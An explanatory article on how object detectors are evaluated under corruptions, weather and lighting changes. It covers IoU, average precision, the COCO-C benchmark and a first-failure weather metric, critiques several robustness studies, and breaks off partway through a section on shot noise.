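# Testing Object Detectors Under Environmental Variation and Added Noise

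## What an object detector reports and how its errors are counted

Object detection is the branch of computer vision that finds and names objects in images. An object detector is a model, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list. Each entry has a rectangular box, a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians, hospitals use them on medical scans, and rescue teams use them to look for missing people in drone footage.

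Developers mostly train and score detectors on clear photographs, but the images detectors receive in use are often worse. Fog or dusk can hide the object, a cheap sensor can add speckle, a radio link can drop data, or somebody can tamper with the image. A robustness test changes the image in a known way and counts how many more mistakes the detector makes.

An image classifier's mistakes are easy to count because it gives each image one label, which is either right or wrong. A detector has to determine how many objects an image contains, where each one is and what it is. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, point out that an attack on a detector can therefore succeed by hiding an object, changing its label or shifting its bounding box.

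### From pixels to boxes

All common detector designs compute many more candidate boxes than there are objects. For each candidate, the network produces up to three kinds of output. The box is four numbers, for instance the centre coordinates, width and height. The class scores estimate how probable each label is, and an objectness score estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any class. Some detectors multiply objectness by the best class score to get the confidence; others have no objectness score and use only the class scores. Training penalises errors in each output through its own loss term, and gradient attacks work by increasing those terms.

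One-stage detectors predict boxes and labels in a single pass over the image, which makes them fast. RetinaNet and early versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once") start from anchors, which are preset box shapes that the network shifts and stretches to fit. Newer models such as FCOS predict a box directly at each position, without anchors.

In two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the best known, a region proposal network scans the image and picks out areas that probably contain an object. A second stage then labels each area and refines its box. Designers usually choose this arrangement for its accuracy, although it is somewhat slower. An object that the proposal network misses never reaches the second stage.

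Transformer detectors, such as DETR and the faster RT-DETR, use attention, which lets any part of the image influence any prediction. The model has a fixed number of slots, and each slot outputs either one object or "no object". Training matches each real object to a single slot, which discourages duplicate detections. Winter and colleagues classify these models as one-stage detectors because they have no proposal step, though many robustness studies list them separately.

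The raw output is then filtered. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) describes the usual steps: remove the candidates that look like background, remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression (which keeps the highest-scoring of several heavily overlapping boxes), and keep the top 100 for each image. The limit of 100 comes from practice on COCO, a standard collection of annotated everyday photographs. Few photographs contain close to 100 objects, so most of these boxes are low-confidence guesses. A deployed system counts only the boxes above a confidence threshold as predictions. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) treats this threshold as a configuration setting.

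### Overlap

To score a box, the tester compares it with the ground truth, meaning the box that a human annotator drew around the object. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one offset sideways by 20 pixels, share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so their IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. Most tests accept a box at an IoU of 0.5 or more, so this one passes. The same 20-pixel offset on a box of 30 by 30 pixels gives an IoU of only 0.2, so a blurred edge is much more likely to make a small object's box fail.

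A box that barely passes the IoU limit counts the same as a perfect one. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the weaknesses of the standard score. COCO reduces the problem by repeating the calculation at ten IoU limits, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averaging the results. The offset box above passes at the four lowest limits and fails at the other six.

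### Precision, recall and average precision

The tester also needs a rule for matching boxes to objects. Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, use a common one. They sort the boxes by confidence and match each in turn to the best-fitting apple that is still unmatched. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a true positive (TP). Any other box is a false positive (FP), including a second box on the same apple. An apple left unmatched is a false negative (FN).

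The rule for matching boxes to objects can change a detector's score. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolkit for sorting detection errors, say that when several boxes qualify for one object, the match goes to the box with the highest overlap. Oksuz and colleagues give it to the box with the highest confidence. Suppose two boxes qualify for a single object, one with confidence 0.9 and IoU 0.6, and the other with confidence 0.4 and IoU 0.8. Matching by confidence ranks the correct box first and gives a perfect score, while matching by overlap ranks a false box first and halves the score.

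Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN). Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which can raise recall but never lower it, and usually lowers precision.

Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. In its plainest form the tester goes down the ranked list and adds up precision, weighted by each gain in recall:

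AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Here Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall after the first n boxes. Suppose a test set contains four objects and the detector returns five boxes.

| Rank | Confidence | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.85 | right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |

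Recall rises at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875, or about 0.69. No box covers the fourth object, so the last quarter of the recall axis adds nothing. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they approximate the area. The PASCAL VOC 2007 contest samples the curve at 11 points, which gives 0.68 here, and COCO samples it at 101, which gives 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. mAP50 is mAP calculated at a single IoU threshold of 0.5. A bare "mAP" often means COCO's average over ten thresholds, which the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) links to a growing interest in how accurately detectors place their boxes. The two figures are not interchangeable, and a ten-point drop in one need not match a ten-point drop in the other.

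Image noise tends to remove detections or lower their confidence scores. The next table shows the worked example after such changes, with precision and recall computed at a threshold of 0.5.

| Change to the list | AP | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| lose the correct box at 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| lose the correct box at 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
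| lose both | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| keep all five, halve every score | 0.69 | no boxes left | 0 |

Losing the strong box lowers AP more than losing the weak one, because the false box at 0.70 then ranks higher relative to the correct ones. At the 0.5 threshold, precision and recall are the same in both cases.

### Four ways to fail

A detector can miss an object, report an object that is not there, give a real object the wrong label, or put the box in the wrong place. Bolya and colleagues define these errors using two IoU thresholds. A mislabelled box overlaps an object by at least 0.5 but has the wrong class. A misplaced box has the right class but overlaps the object by between 0.1 and 0.5. A box with an overlap below 0.1 is on background and counts as reporting an object that is not there. They also define categories for duplicates and for boxes that are both misplaced and mislabelled.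 To measure how much each type of error matters, they correct all errors of that type and see how much AP rises.

How much a false box lowers AP depends on its rank. In the worked example, deleting the false box at rank 3 raises AP to 0.75, while deleting the one at rank 5 leaves it unchanged. A wrong label or misplaced box can also count twice, as a false box and as a missed object, so a modest shift in position can lower the score as much as missing one object and reporting another that isn't there.

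Sorting errors by type is also the fallback when AP cannot be computed. General vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can list boxes but may not give confidence scores, which are needed to rank the boxes and plot the precision-recall curve. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) uses the TIDE categories for this reason.

Some of the four errors matter more than others to someone relying on the output. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested detectors that search drone images for missing people. Simulated sun glare on water raised the number of false boxes from one Faster R-CNN model from 33 to 655. False boxes waste an operator's time, but the operator can see them. Most of the other conditions made the detectors miss people, while the boxes they still drew were mostly on people. An operator can't see these misses,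 because the output for a frame in which the detector missed everyone looks the same as the output for an empty frame.

### What AP can hide at a working threshold

AP summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. The last row of the table above shows how much AP can differ from performance at a single threshold. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) note in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that AP depends only on the order of the scores. If noise halves every score, the order doesn't change and AP stays at 0.69, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 stops reporting objects. Real noise rarely affects all scores equally. Because AP ranks boxes from all the test images together, noise that lowers scores more in some images than in others changes the order, and AP then reflects part of the damage.

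The same paper describes three hypothetical detectors that all have an AP of 0.5 but would suit different uses, such as helping a rescue team or guiding a robot arm. One finds half the objects and makes no false reports. Another finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box for each. The third lies in between.

AP also does little to penalize false boxes at the bottom of the list. Adding a hundred false boxes below the last entry in the worked example leaves AP at 0.69, though only 3 of the 105 boxes are right. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues show that AP is highest with the threshold at zero, which makes it useless for choosing one, and they argue for scoring only the boxes a deployed system would keep. In the apple study, RT-DETR-L reached an mAP50 of 0.951, close to the best of six models. With the threshold at 0.05 it found 97% of the apples, but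 more than three quarters of its boxes were false. Few growers would use a threshold that low, so the example somewhat overstates the practical problem, but a reader could not tell from the mAP50 alone that the model produced so many false boxes.

There is still a good case for AP, because confidence scores from different models are not on a common scale. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of text-prompted detectors, found that one object could score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. It therefore compares models by mAP, so that the result does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold. Even within one model, a single threshold treats objects unequally. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026), the threshold had to be 3.7 times lower to find half of the small objects than to find half of the large ones.

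Part of the drop in a detector's score on degraded images can come from using a threshold chosen for clean ones. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran a small YOLO model on 1,650 photographs of people and degraded them in 17 ways. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best threshold was 0.272 on clean images and 0.113 under Gaussian noise, which adds a random value to every pixel. Under fog it hardly changed. With the clean-image threshold, the noise lowered F1 from 0.862 to 0.441. Using the best threshold for the noisy images raised F1 only to 0.486, recovering about a tenth of the loss.

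So adjusting the threshold could not have recovered most of that loss. *ContextShift* (2026) reports a similar result for objects in altered surroundings. Most of the newly missed objects had no overlapping box at any confidence, and lowering the threshold recovered only some of them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that a threshold tuned on familiar images does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

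It is sensible to report both kinds of score. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set each threshold on clean images, keep it unchanged, and report mAP50 beside the resulting recall. If recall falls sharply while mAP50 holds steady, the detector is still finding the objects but scoring them below the threshold. In their mildest low-light test, which removes about two thirds of the light, RT-DETR's recall fell from 0.888 to 0.260 and its mAP50 from 0.929 to 0.421. Both drops are serious, but a reader given only mAP50 would underestimate how many people the system had stopped finding.

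### Where the change comes from

Light, weather, terrain and camouflage alter the scene before the camera records it. The sensor and the data link then add errors of their own, such as random fluctuation in dim light, stuck pixels and corrupted data. None of these processes normally has anything to do with the particular detector that will read the image. An adversarial attack does, because the attacker computes the change against a model. Winter and colleagues write this as a search for the change δ that raises the model's loss L the most on an image x with correct answer y, while moving no pixel value by more than a budget ε:

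maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A pattern that someone optimises against a detector and prints on a shirt belongs with the computed changes, even though it reaches the camera through the scene, as fog does. How a change enters the image does not determine its kind.

To measure the effect of scene and sensor changes, testers usually degrade many images, compute AP for each condition and take the mean. Corruption benchmarks publish this mean as mean performance under corruption (mPC) or as a share of the clean score (rPC). The mean is a fair forecast if conditions in the field resemble the mix in the test, but it can hide a total failure. At the strongest settings in the drone study, one YOLO model had a recall of 0.855 in rain and zero in low light.

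Tests against attacks should measure the worst case, since an adversary picks the most harmful change available. In practice, testers cannot search every change within the budget, so they run the strongest attack they have. The AP they measure is an upper limit on the detector's AP under a better attack.

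## The standard corruption suites and their scores

Most tests of scene and sensor changes derive from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and degraded each one by computer in 15 ways at five strengths. They fixed these 75 conditions so that researchers could not pick the distortions that suited their own methods.

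### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

| Group | Corruptions for testing | Held out for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Shot noise arises because light reaches the sensor as separate photons. Impulse noise can come from bit errors and is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object, and frost imitates ice on the lens. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. The grouping is a little inconsistent.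 Brightness counts as weather because daylight varies, but contrast counts as digital even though it also depends on the light.

The simulators are partly random, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so images in the Gaussian noise set have slight compression damage too.

Severity runs from 1 to 5, from damage that hardly matters to damage that all but destroys the picture. The levels have no common unit, so fog at level 3 may be much easier to see through than blur at level 3. To make corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

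CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s. The mean of the 15 results is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and AlexNet's is 100% by construction. ResNet-50, a later network, scored a better 76.7%, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Its lower mCE therefore came from its accuracy on clean photographs, since the corruptions added about as many errors as they did for AlexNet. For detectors too, a better score on corrupted images may reflect only better accuracy on clean ones.

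ImageNet-C measures how well a model handles corruptions it hasn't seen, so training on its 15 corruptions would make the score misleadingly good. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 conditions. The 2019 version only discourages this and asks researchers to declare it. They may train models on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and tune them on the four held-out corruptions.

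### From labels to boxes

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the suite for detectors. The original code worked only on square colour images of set sizes, so they rewrote it to accept images of any shape, including greyscale ones. They then applied all 75 conditions to the test images of COCO, the similar Pascal VOC collection, and the Cityscapes collection of street scenes, producing COCO-C, Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C. They kept the strict rule that developers should not train on any of the corruptions and should use only the four held-out ones for validation.

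Their formulas for the two summary scores, mPC and rPC (relative performance under corruption), are:

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σₛ P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P_clean

P(c, s) is the detector's score on corruption c at severity s, N_c is the number of corruptions (15), and N_s is the number of severity levels (5). The score is AP50 on Pascal and COCO's ten-threshold AP on the other two datasets. COCO's validation set has 5,000 images, so computing mPC once on it takes 375,000 runs of the detector. All 75 conditions have equal weight, so snow counts as much when scoring a detector for a warehouse robot as when scoring one for a car.

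The 2019 baselines performed poorly on corrupted images. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 36.3 to 18.2 AP on COCO, from 36.4 to 12.2 AP on Cityscapes, and from 80.5 to 48.6 AP50 on Pascal. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes, which had the largest relative drop, contains many small objects. They also found that the size of the change in pixel values was a poor predictor of the drop in performance.

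The backbone of a detector turns the image into features, and the head turns those features into boxes and labels. A stronger backbone improved scores on corrupted images more than a better head did. With the strongest of four backbones, Faster R-CNN gained about five points on both clean and corrupted images, reaching 41.3 AP on COCO and 23.4 on COCO-C, but it still lost about 18 points to the corruptions. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head on the original backbone, gained four points on clean images but only two on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues infer that a better head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector they tested, had a stronger backbone, a better head and extra training data. It fell from 50.6 AP on clean images to 32.7 on corrupted ones, also a loss of about 18 points.

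This pattern makes rPC hard to interpret. If corruption lowers every detector's score by 18 points, a detector that starts at 36 keeps half its score and one that starts at 50 keeps nearly two thirds. The second has the better rPC even though both lost the same number of points.

### Training on stylised images

Michaelis and colleagues also tried a remedy meant to make detectors rely less on texture and more on shape. They used AdaIN, a style-transfer method, to repaint the training photographs in the textures of randomly chosen paintings. They then trained one Faster R-CNN model on the ordinary photographs, one on the repainted versions alone, and one on both.

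| Test set | Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C (AP50) | ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| | repainted | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| | both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO-C (AP) | ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| | repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes-C (AP) | ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| | repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
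| | both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both the original and repainted images raised mPC by 16% on Pascal, 12% on COCO and 41% on Cityscapes, and lowered scores on clean images by at most 1.7 points. The method needs no new labels, and the benchmark's rules allow it because repainting is not one of the 15 corruptions. It also helped in smaller tests on real weather, night driving and realistic simulated fog.

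rPC can be misleading on its own, as the model trained only on repainted images shows. On COCO, it had the lowest mPC of the three models but the highest rPC, because its clean score had fallen so far. Choosing by rPC alone would have selected the worst detector. Michaelis and colleagues rank models by mPC, which seems right, and rPC is best read alongside the clean score.

### COCO-C scores in 2025 and 2026

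Many newer detectors are open-vocabulary models, which look for whatever objects a user names in text instead of a fixed list of classes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran several of them through the 2019 benchmark, using all 15 corruptions and five severities, in *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation*. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method for corruption robustness, reports scores for several fixed-class detectors, including the small YOLOv8s. The table compares some of these results with two from 2019.

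| Detector | Source | Clean AP | COCO-C | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Michaelis and colleagues | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | Michaelis and colleagues | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |
| GLIP-T (B) | Feng and colleagues | 44.9 | 27.8 | 17.1 | 62% |
| YOLO-World Large | Feng and colleagues | 45.7 | 28.5 | 17.2 | 62% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | Feng and colleagues | 48.5 | 32.3 | 16.2 | 67% |
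| OV-DINO (B) | Feng and colleagues | 53.5 | 35.8 | 17.7 | 67% |
| YOLOv8s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% |

Scores on COCO-C have improved less than the change in technology would suggest. OV-DINO, a transformer detector with large-scale pre-training, beats the best 2019 model by about three points on both clean and corrupted images. The newer open-vocabulary detectors still lose 16 to 18 points on corrupted images. Most of the gain since Faster R-CNN comes from higher scores on clean images, as it did for classifiers between AlexNet and ResNet. The comparison slightly understates current technology, since Swin-T is a small backbone and larger models score higher on clean COCO. Training methods help a little. The one in *Suppress and Diversify* raised YOLOv8s from 25.5 to 27.0 on COCO-C but lowered its score on clean images by 1.1 points.

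Results on Cityscapes-C are more encouraging. In 2019, Faster R-CNN kept 12.2 of its 36.4 points. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Grounding DINO kept 21.1 of 30.6 and OV-DINO kept 24.8 of 34.9, so both scored far higher than Faster R-CNN on corrupted street scenes despite starting lower. The small objects are still there, so they cannot be the whole reason for the 2019 result. Training data is a more likely reason, because the 2019 model was trained on a few thousand Cityscapes street scenes taken in clear conditions, while the newer detectors were trained on far larger and more varied collections.

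The Cityscapes results also show that rPC can be misleading. RegionCLIP, an older open-vocabulary model, scored 3.2 on clean images and 2.3 on corrupted ones. Its rPC of 72.4% is higher than Grounding DINO's 68.9%, although RegionCLIP finds almost nothing on either set of images.

#### Backbones and pre-training

The 2019 finding about backbones has held up. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) found that open-vocabulary detectors with similar vision backbones are about equally robust, because their features collapse at similar layers. Differences in pre-training strategy contributed little. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, attribute much of the robustness to the scale of the pre-training data. Both could be right if large-scale pre-training matters a lot but the exact strategy does not. Pathak and colleagues also warn that test sets with large, isolated objects make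 detectors look more robust than they are.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports similar findings from a larger test of 61 detectors. Transformer backbones were generally more robust to corruption than convolutional ones, although ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, came close. The rest of the detector's design mattered less. For example, DINO, a transformer detector, did relatively well with a large Swin backbone but very poorly with ResNet-50. The number of parameters had only a moderate effect.

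Better training can improve robustness beyond what a strong backbone provides. The method proposed in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) scored 6.3 points higher in mPC on Cityscapes-C than Faster R-CNN with DINOv2, a large pre-trained backbone.

#### What the average hides

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* mainly scores a detector by its lowest mAP under any corruption at severity 3, and every detector scored badly. The benchmark adds eight "3D" corruptions to the usual 15, and a few of them, including two motion blurs and a fog, made detectors fail almost completely. Scores under most other corruptions were reasonable, though well below those on clean images.

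Some conditions in the standard suite are just as bad. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), YOLO-World's mAP approached zero at high severities of Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and pixelation. An mPC of 28.5 does not show these near-zero results. Some detectors hold up more evenly. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025) used its own graded levels of noise, blur and other damage, and found OWLv2 the most stable model. The older OWL-ViT and Detic dropped sharply at the most severe levels.

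Scores also depend on which severities they cover. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) gives Grounding DINO an average of 20.6 on COCO-C, against the 32.3 that Feng and colleagues report. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure covers only the top severity. Grounding DINO scored 44.2 in fog and 44.1 under changed brightness, but only 13.7 under Gaussian noise, 7.5 behind frosted glass, 6.7 under zoom blur and 5.3 on pixelated images. A method that adapts the model to the incoming images raised the average to 24.1.

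### Finding the point of failure

A score averaged over five severities cannot show where a detector stops working. Suppose one detector's AP at the five levels of fog is 32, 28, 24, 20 and 16, and another's is 40, 38, 35, 5 and 2. Both average 24. The second is better in light fog but useless in thick fog, and its owner would want to know how thick the fog can get before it fails. Publishing the five scores separately would show that the collapse happens between levels 3 and 4, but not where between them.

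Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, raise this objection to fixed severities and propose a different measure. They increase the simulated weather gradually until the detector's output changes, and record the strength at which that first happens. They call this strength the first failure coefficient (FFC), and its average over a test set the AFFC. For a detector M, an image x and a simulator φ that adds weather of strength i:

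FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) ≠ M(x) }

AFFC = (1/|T|) Σ FFC(x), summed over all images x in the test set T

Strength runs from 0, the original image, to 1, the simulator's maximum. The output counts as unchanged if the class is the same and the new box overlaps the old one by more than a set amount. A higher AFFC is better, and a detector that never fails gets 100%.

The program runs the detector on the clean image, then raises the strength in steps of 2.5% until the output differs from the clean result. This takes at most 41 runs for each image and condition. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the range, would need about six, but it gives the right answer only if a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one.

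Pettersen and Zhu tested four models on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, under seven conditions from the road-image simulator Automold. The tests took no more than 11 hours on a desktop computer. The table gives the AFFC for each condition.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | "Detectron2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
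| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Shadow | 51.2% | 19.5% | 20.2% | 10.4% |
| Sun flare | 84.4% | 52.7% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Brightening | 100% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Darkening | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Overall | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN came first in every condition, and its output never changed under brightening, even at full strength. The two YOLO models performed almost equally well overall, despite the years of development between them.

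Pettersen and Zhu treat these averages as operating limits. Faster R-CNN's AFFC in fog is 70%, so they conclude that relying on the model above that strength is dangerous. But an average is not a safe limit. The standard deviation in fog was 18.4 points, so if the failure points are normally distributed, half the images fail before 70% and about one in six before 52%. A carmaker would need a strength below which very few images fail, which could be calculated from the same data. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a threshold may have to take the standard deviation into account.

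#### The retraining experiment

In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu used AFFC to judge whether training on simulated weather helps. They tested detectors that Oxford Brookes University's autonomous racing team had built from YOLOv5s to find the coloured cones along a track. The starting model, which had no bad-weather training, had an AFFC of 83.9% on 100 track images. A version with extra training on the seven simulated conditions reached 89.6%. Two later versions, one trained on more synthetic images and one that also used real photographs of bad conditions, scored slightly below 89.6% but above the starting model.

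The gains from retraining varied by condition. Under sun flare the AFFC rose from 65% to 92.5%, and under brightening from 86.7% to 100%. Scores in rain and darkness rose by only two to five points. In snow, the best retrained model scored 69.7%, below the starting model's 72.4%. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that extra training brings diminishing returns and may make a model forget some of what it had learned.

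That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The first retrained model also received more pictures of orange cones, which were too scarce in the original training set, so the weather images may not account for all of the improvement. The models also trained on the same seven kinds of conditions used in the test, which the ImageNet-C rule is meant to discourage. The results therefore don't show how well a detector would handle conditions it hasn't trained on.

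### How far to trust the AFFC results

The biggest uncertainty is whether failure is monotonic, meaning that a detector that has failed stays failed as conditions get worse. Pettersen and Zhu say they do not know. Scores over a whole test set tend to fall steadily. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of three YOLO models and RT-DETR on COCO declined with each increase in severity. Results for single objects can go the other way. In *Differences in Detection* (2026), a Mask R-CNN model found some objects only after Gaussian noise was added to the images. AFFC depends on single images, so the second result is more relevant.

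If failure is not monotonic, a detector might fail at 20% and work again at 30%, so the AFFC would no longer separate the levels where the detector works from those where it fails. The step-by-step search would still find the first failure among the levels it tests, although it could miss one that occurs only between steps. Binary search could miss the first failure and return a later one.

The simulators cause a second problem. As the simulated snow increased, the confidence of all four models dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% strength and then recovered. In rain, it dropped abruptly at about 40% and again at about 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drops to the simulator because they occurred at the same strengths in every model. The rain scores fit that explanation closely, since three models have an AFFC close to 40% and Faster R-CNN has one of 62%. The failure points vary widely between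 images, so the match could be a coincidence, but the scores could also reflect the strengths at which Automold changes how it draws rain. The low snow scores are suspect for the same reason.

A more basic flaw in the comparison between models is that Pettersen and Zhu list Detectron2 as a model without naming the detector design they ran. Detectron2 is a software library from Facebook's AI researchers that contains several designs, including Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Its last place is therefore not evidence against any particular design. If Pettersen and Zhu ran the library's version of Faster R-CNN, the best and worst results in the table belong to the same design.

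Pettersen and Zhu also count only the detection with the highest confidence in each image. A detector could miss every pedestrian in a street scene and still pass, as long as its top detection was still the same car. It could also fail without missing any object, if the top two detections were cars with similar confidence scores and they swapped ranks. The test compares the output with the detector's own output on the clean image, so a detector that is wrong on the clean image passes if it repeats the mistake.

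These choices may explain why the ranking differs from the one on COCO-C. *Suppress and Diversify* reports that Faster R-CNN fell from 37.6 to 17.5 points on COCO-C and YOLOv5s fell from 39.8 to 19.9, so YOLOv5s was slightly ahead on both mPC and rPC. The two tests use different images and kinds of damage, so their rankings need not agree. Still, Faster R-CNN's 29-point lead on 100 images is not enough to show that two-stage detectors are safer in bad weather.

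The gradual scale is still worth keeping. A tester could raise the strength in the same steps, compute ordinary AP or recall over all objects at each one, and report the strength at which the score drops below an acceptable level. That would locate the failure without relying on a single box per image. The strengths would still need to correspond to physical measurements. Pettersen and Zhu note that someone has to match the simulator's fog scale to visibility and its rain scale to millimetres per hour, and until then a driver can't tell whether the fog outside is at 50% or 70%.

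## Changes in lighting

Light has a physical scale, unlike simulated fog and rain. Each pixel of a camera sensor converts photons into electrons, which the camera measures. Photographers measure changes in light in stops, and each stop doubles or halves the amount of light.

### Exposure, dynamic range, glare and shadow

A camera's exposure, the amount of light it collects, depends on the shutter time t and the f-number F, which is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening:

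exposure ∝ t / F²

The textbook chapter *Photography and camera 101* describes the drawbacks of three ways to brighten a picture. A longer shutter time blurs moving objects, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. Raising the gain, which cameras label ISO, brightens the picture without collecting more light, so it amplifies the noise too.

Automatic exposure normally brings the average brightness of a picture to middle grey. This makes a snowfield too dark, and a bright sky can make the people below it too dark as well. In tests for *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017), a pedestrian detector missed people in badly exposed frames of this kind.

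No setting helps when the scene exceeds the sensor's dynamic range, the ratio between the most light a pixel can hold before it turns pure white and the least it can distinguish from its own noise. According to *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a chapter of the same textbook, a phone captures 10 to 12 stops and a full-frame camera about 14, while an outdoor scene with sun and shadow can exceed 20. A pedestrian in the shade may come out solid black, and software cannot recover detail from an area where every pixel has the same value.

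Bright light also scatters inside the lens, leaving streaks and haze known as lens flare. *FlareX* (2025) shows examples in which flare hid bicycles and motorcycles from a detector or made it label a bicycle as a motorcycle. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency-vehicle lights, notes that few researchers have measured the effect of flare on detectors. In the drone test by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, sun glare on water lowered Faster R-CNN's recall from 0.879 to 0.629, as well as multiplying its false boxes.

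A shadow darkens only part of the picture and adds an edge that belongs to no object. Uniform darkening should have a mild effect because it preserves the ratio between neighbouring pixel values. The YOLO models that Pettersen and Zhu tested failed much earlier on the shadow scale than on the darkening scale, though the two scales are not directly comparable. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) simulates shadows by changing the strength and angle of a light source in a virtual scene, but it tests the detection of lane markings, not objects.

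### Shot noise and simulated darkness

Photons arrive at random times, so a pixel that collects N photons on average will collect somewhat more or fewer in any one picture. This variation is shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √N and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is:

SNR = N / √N = √N

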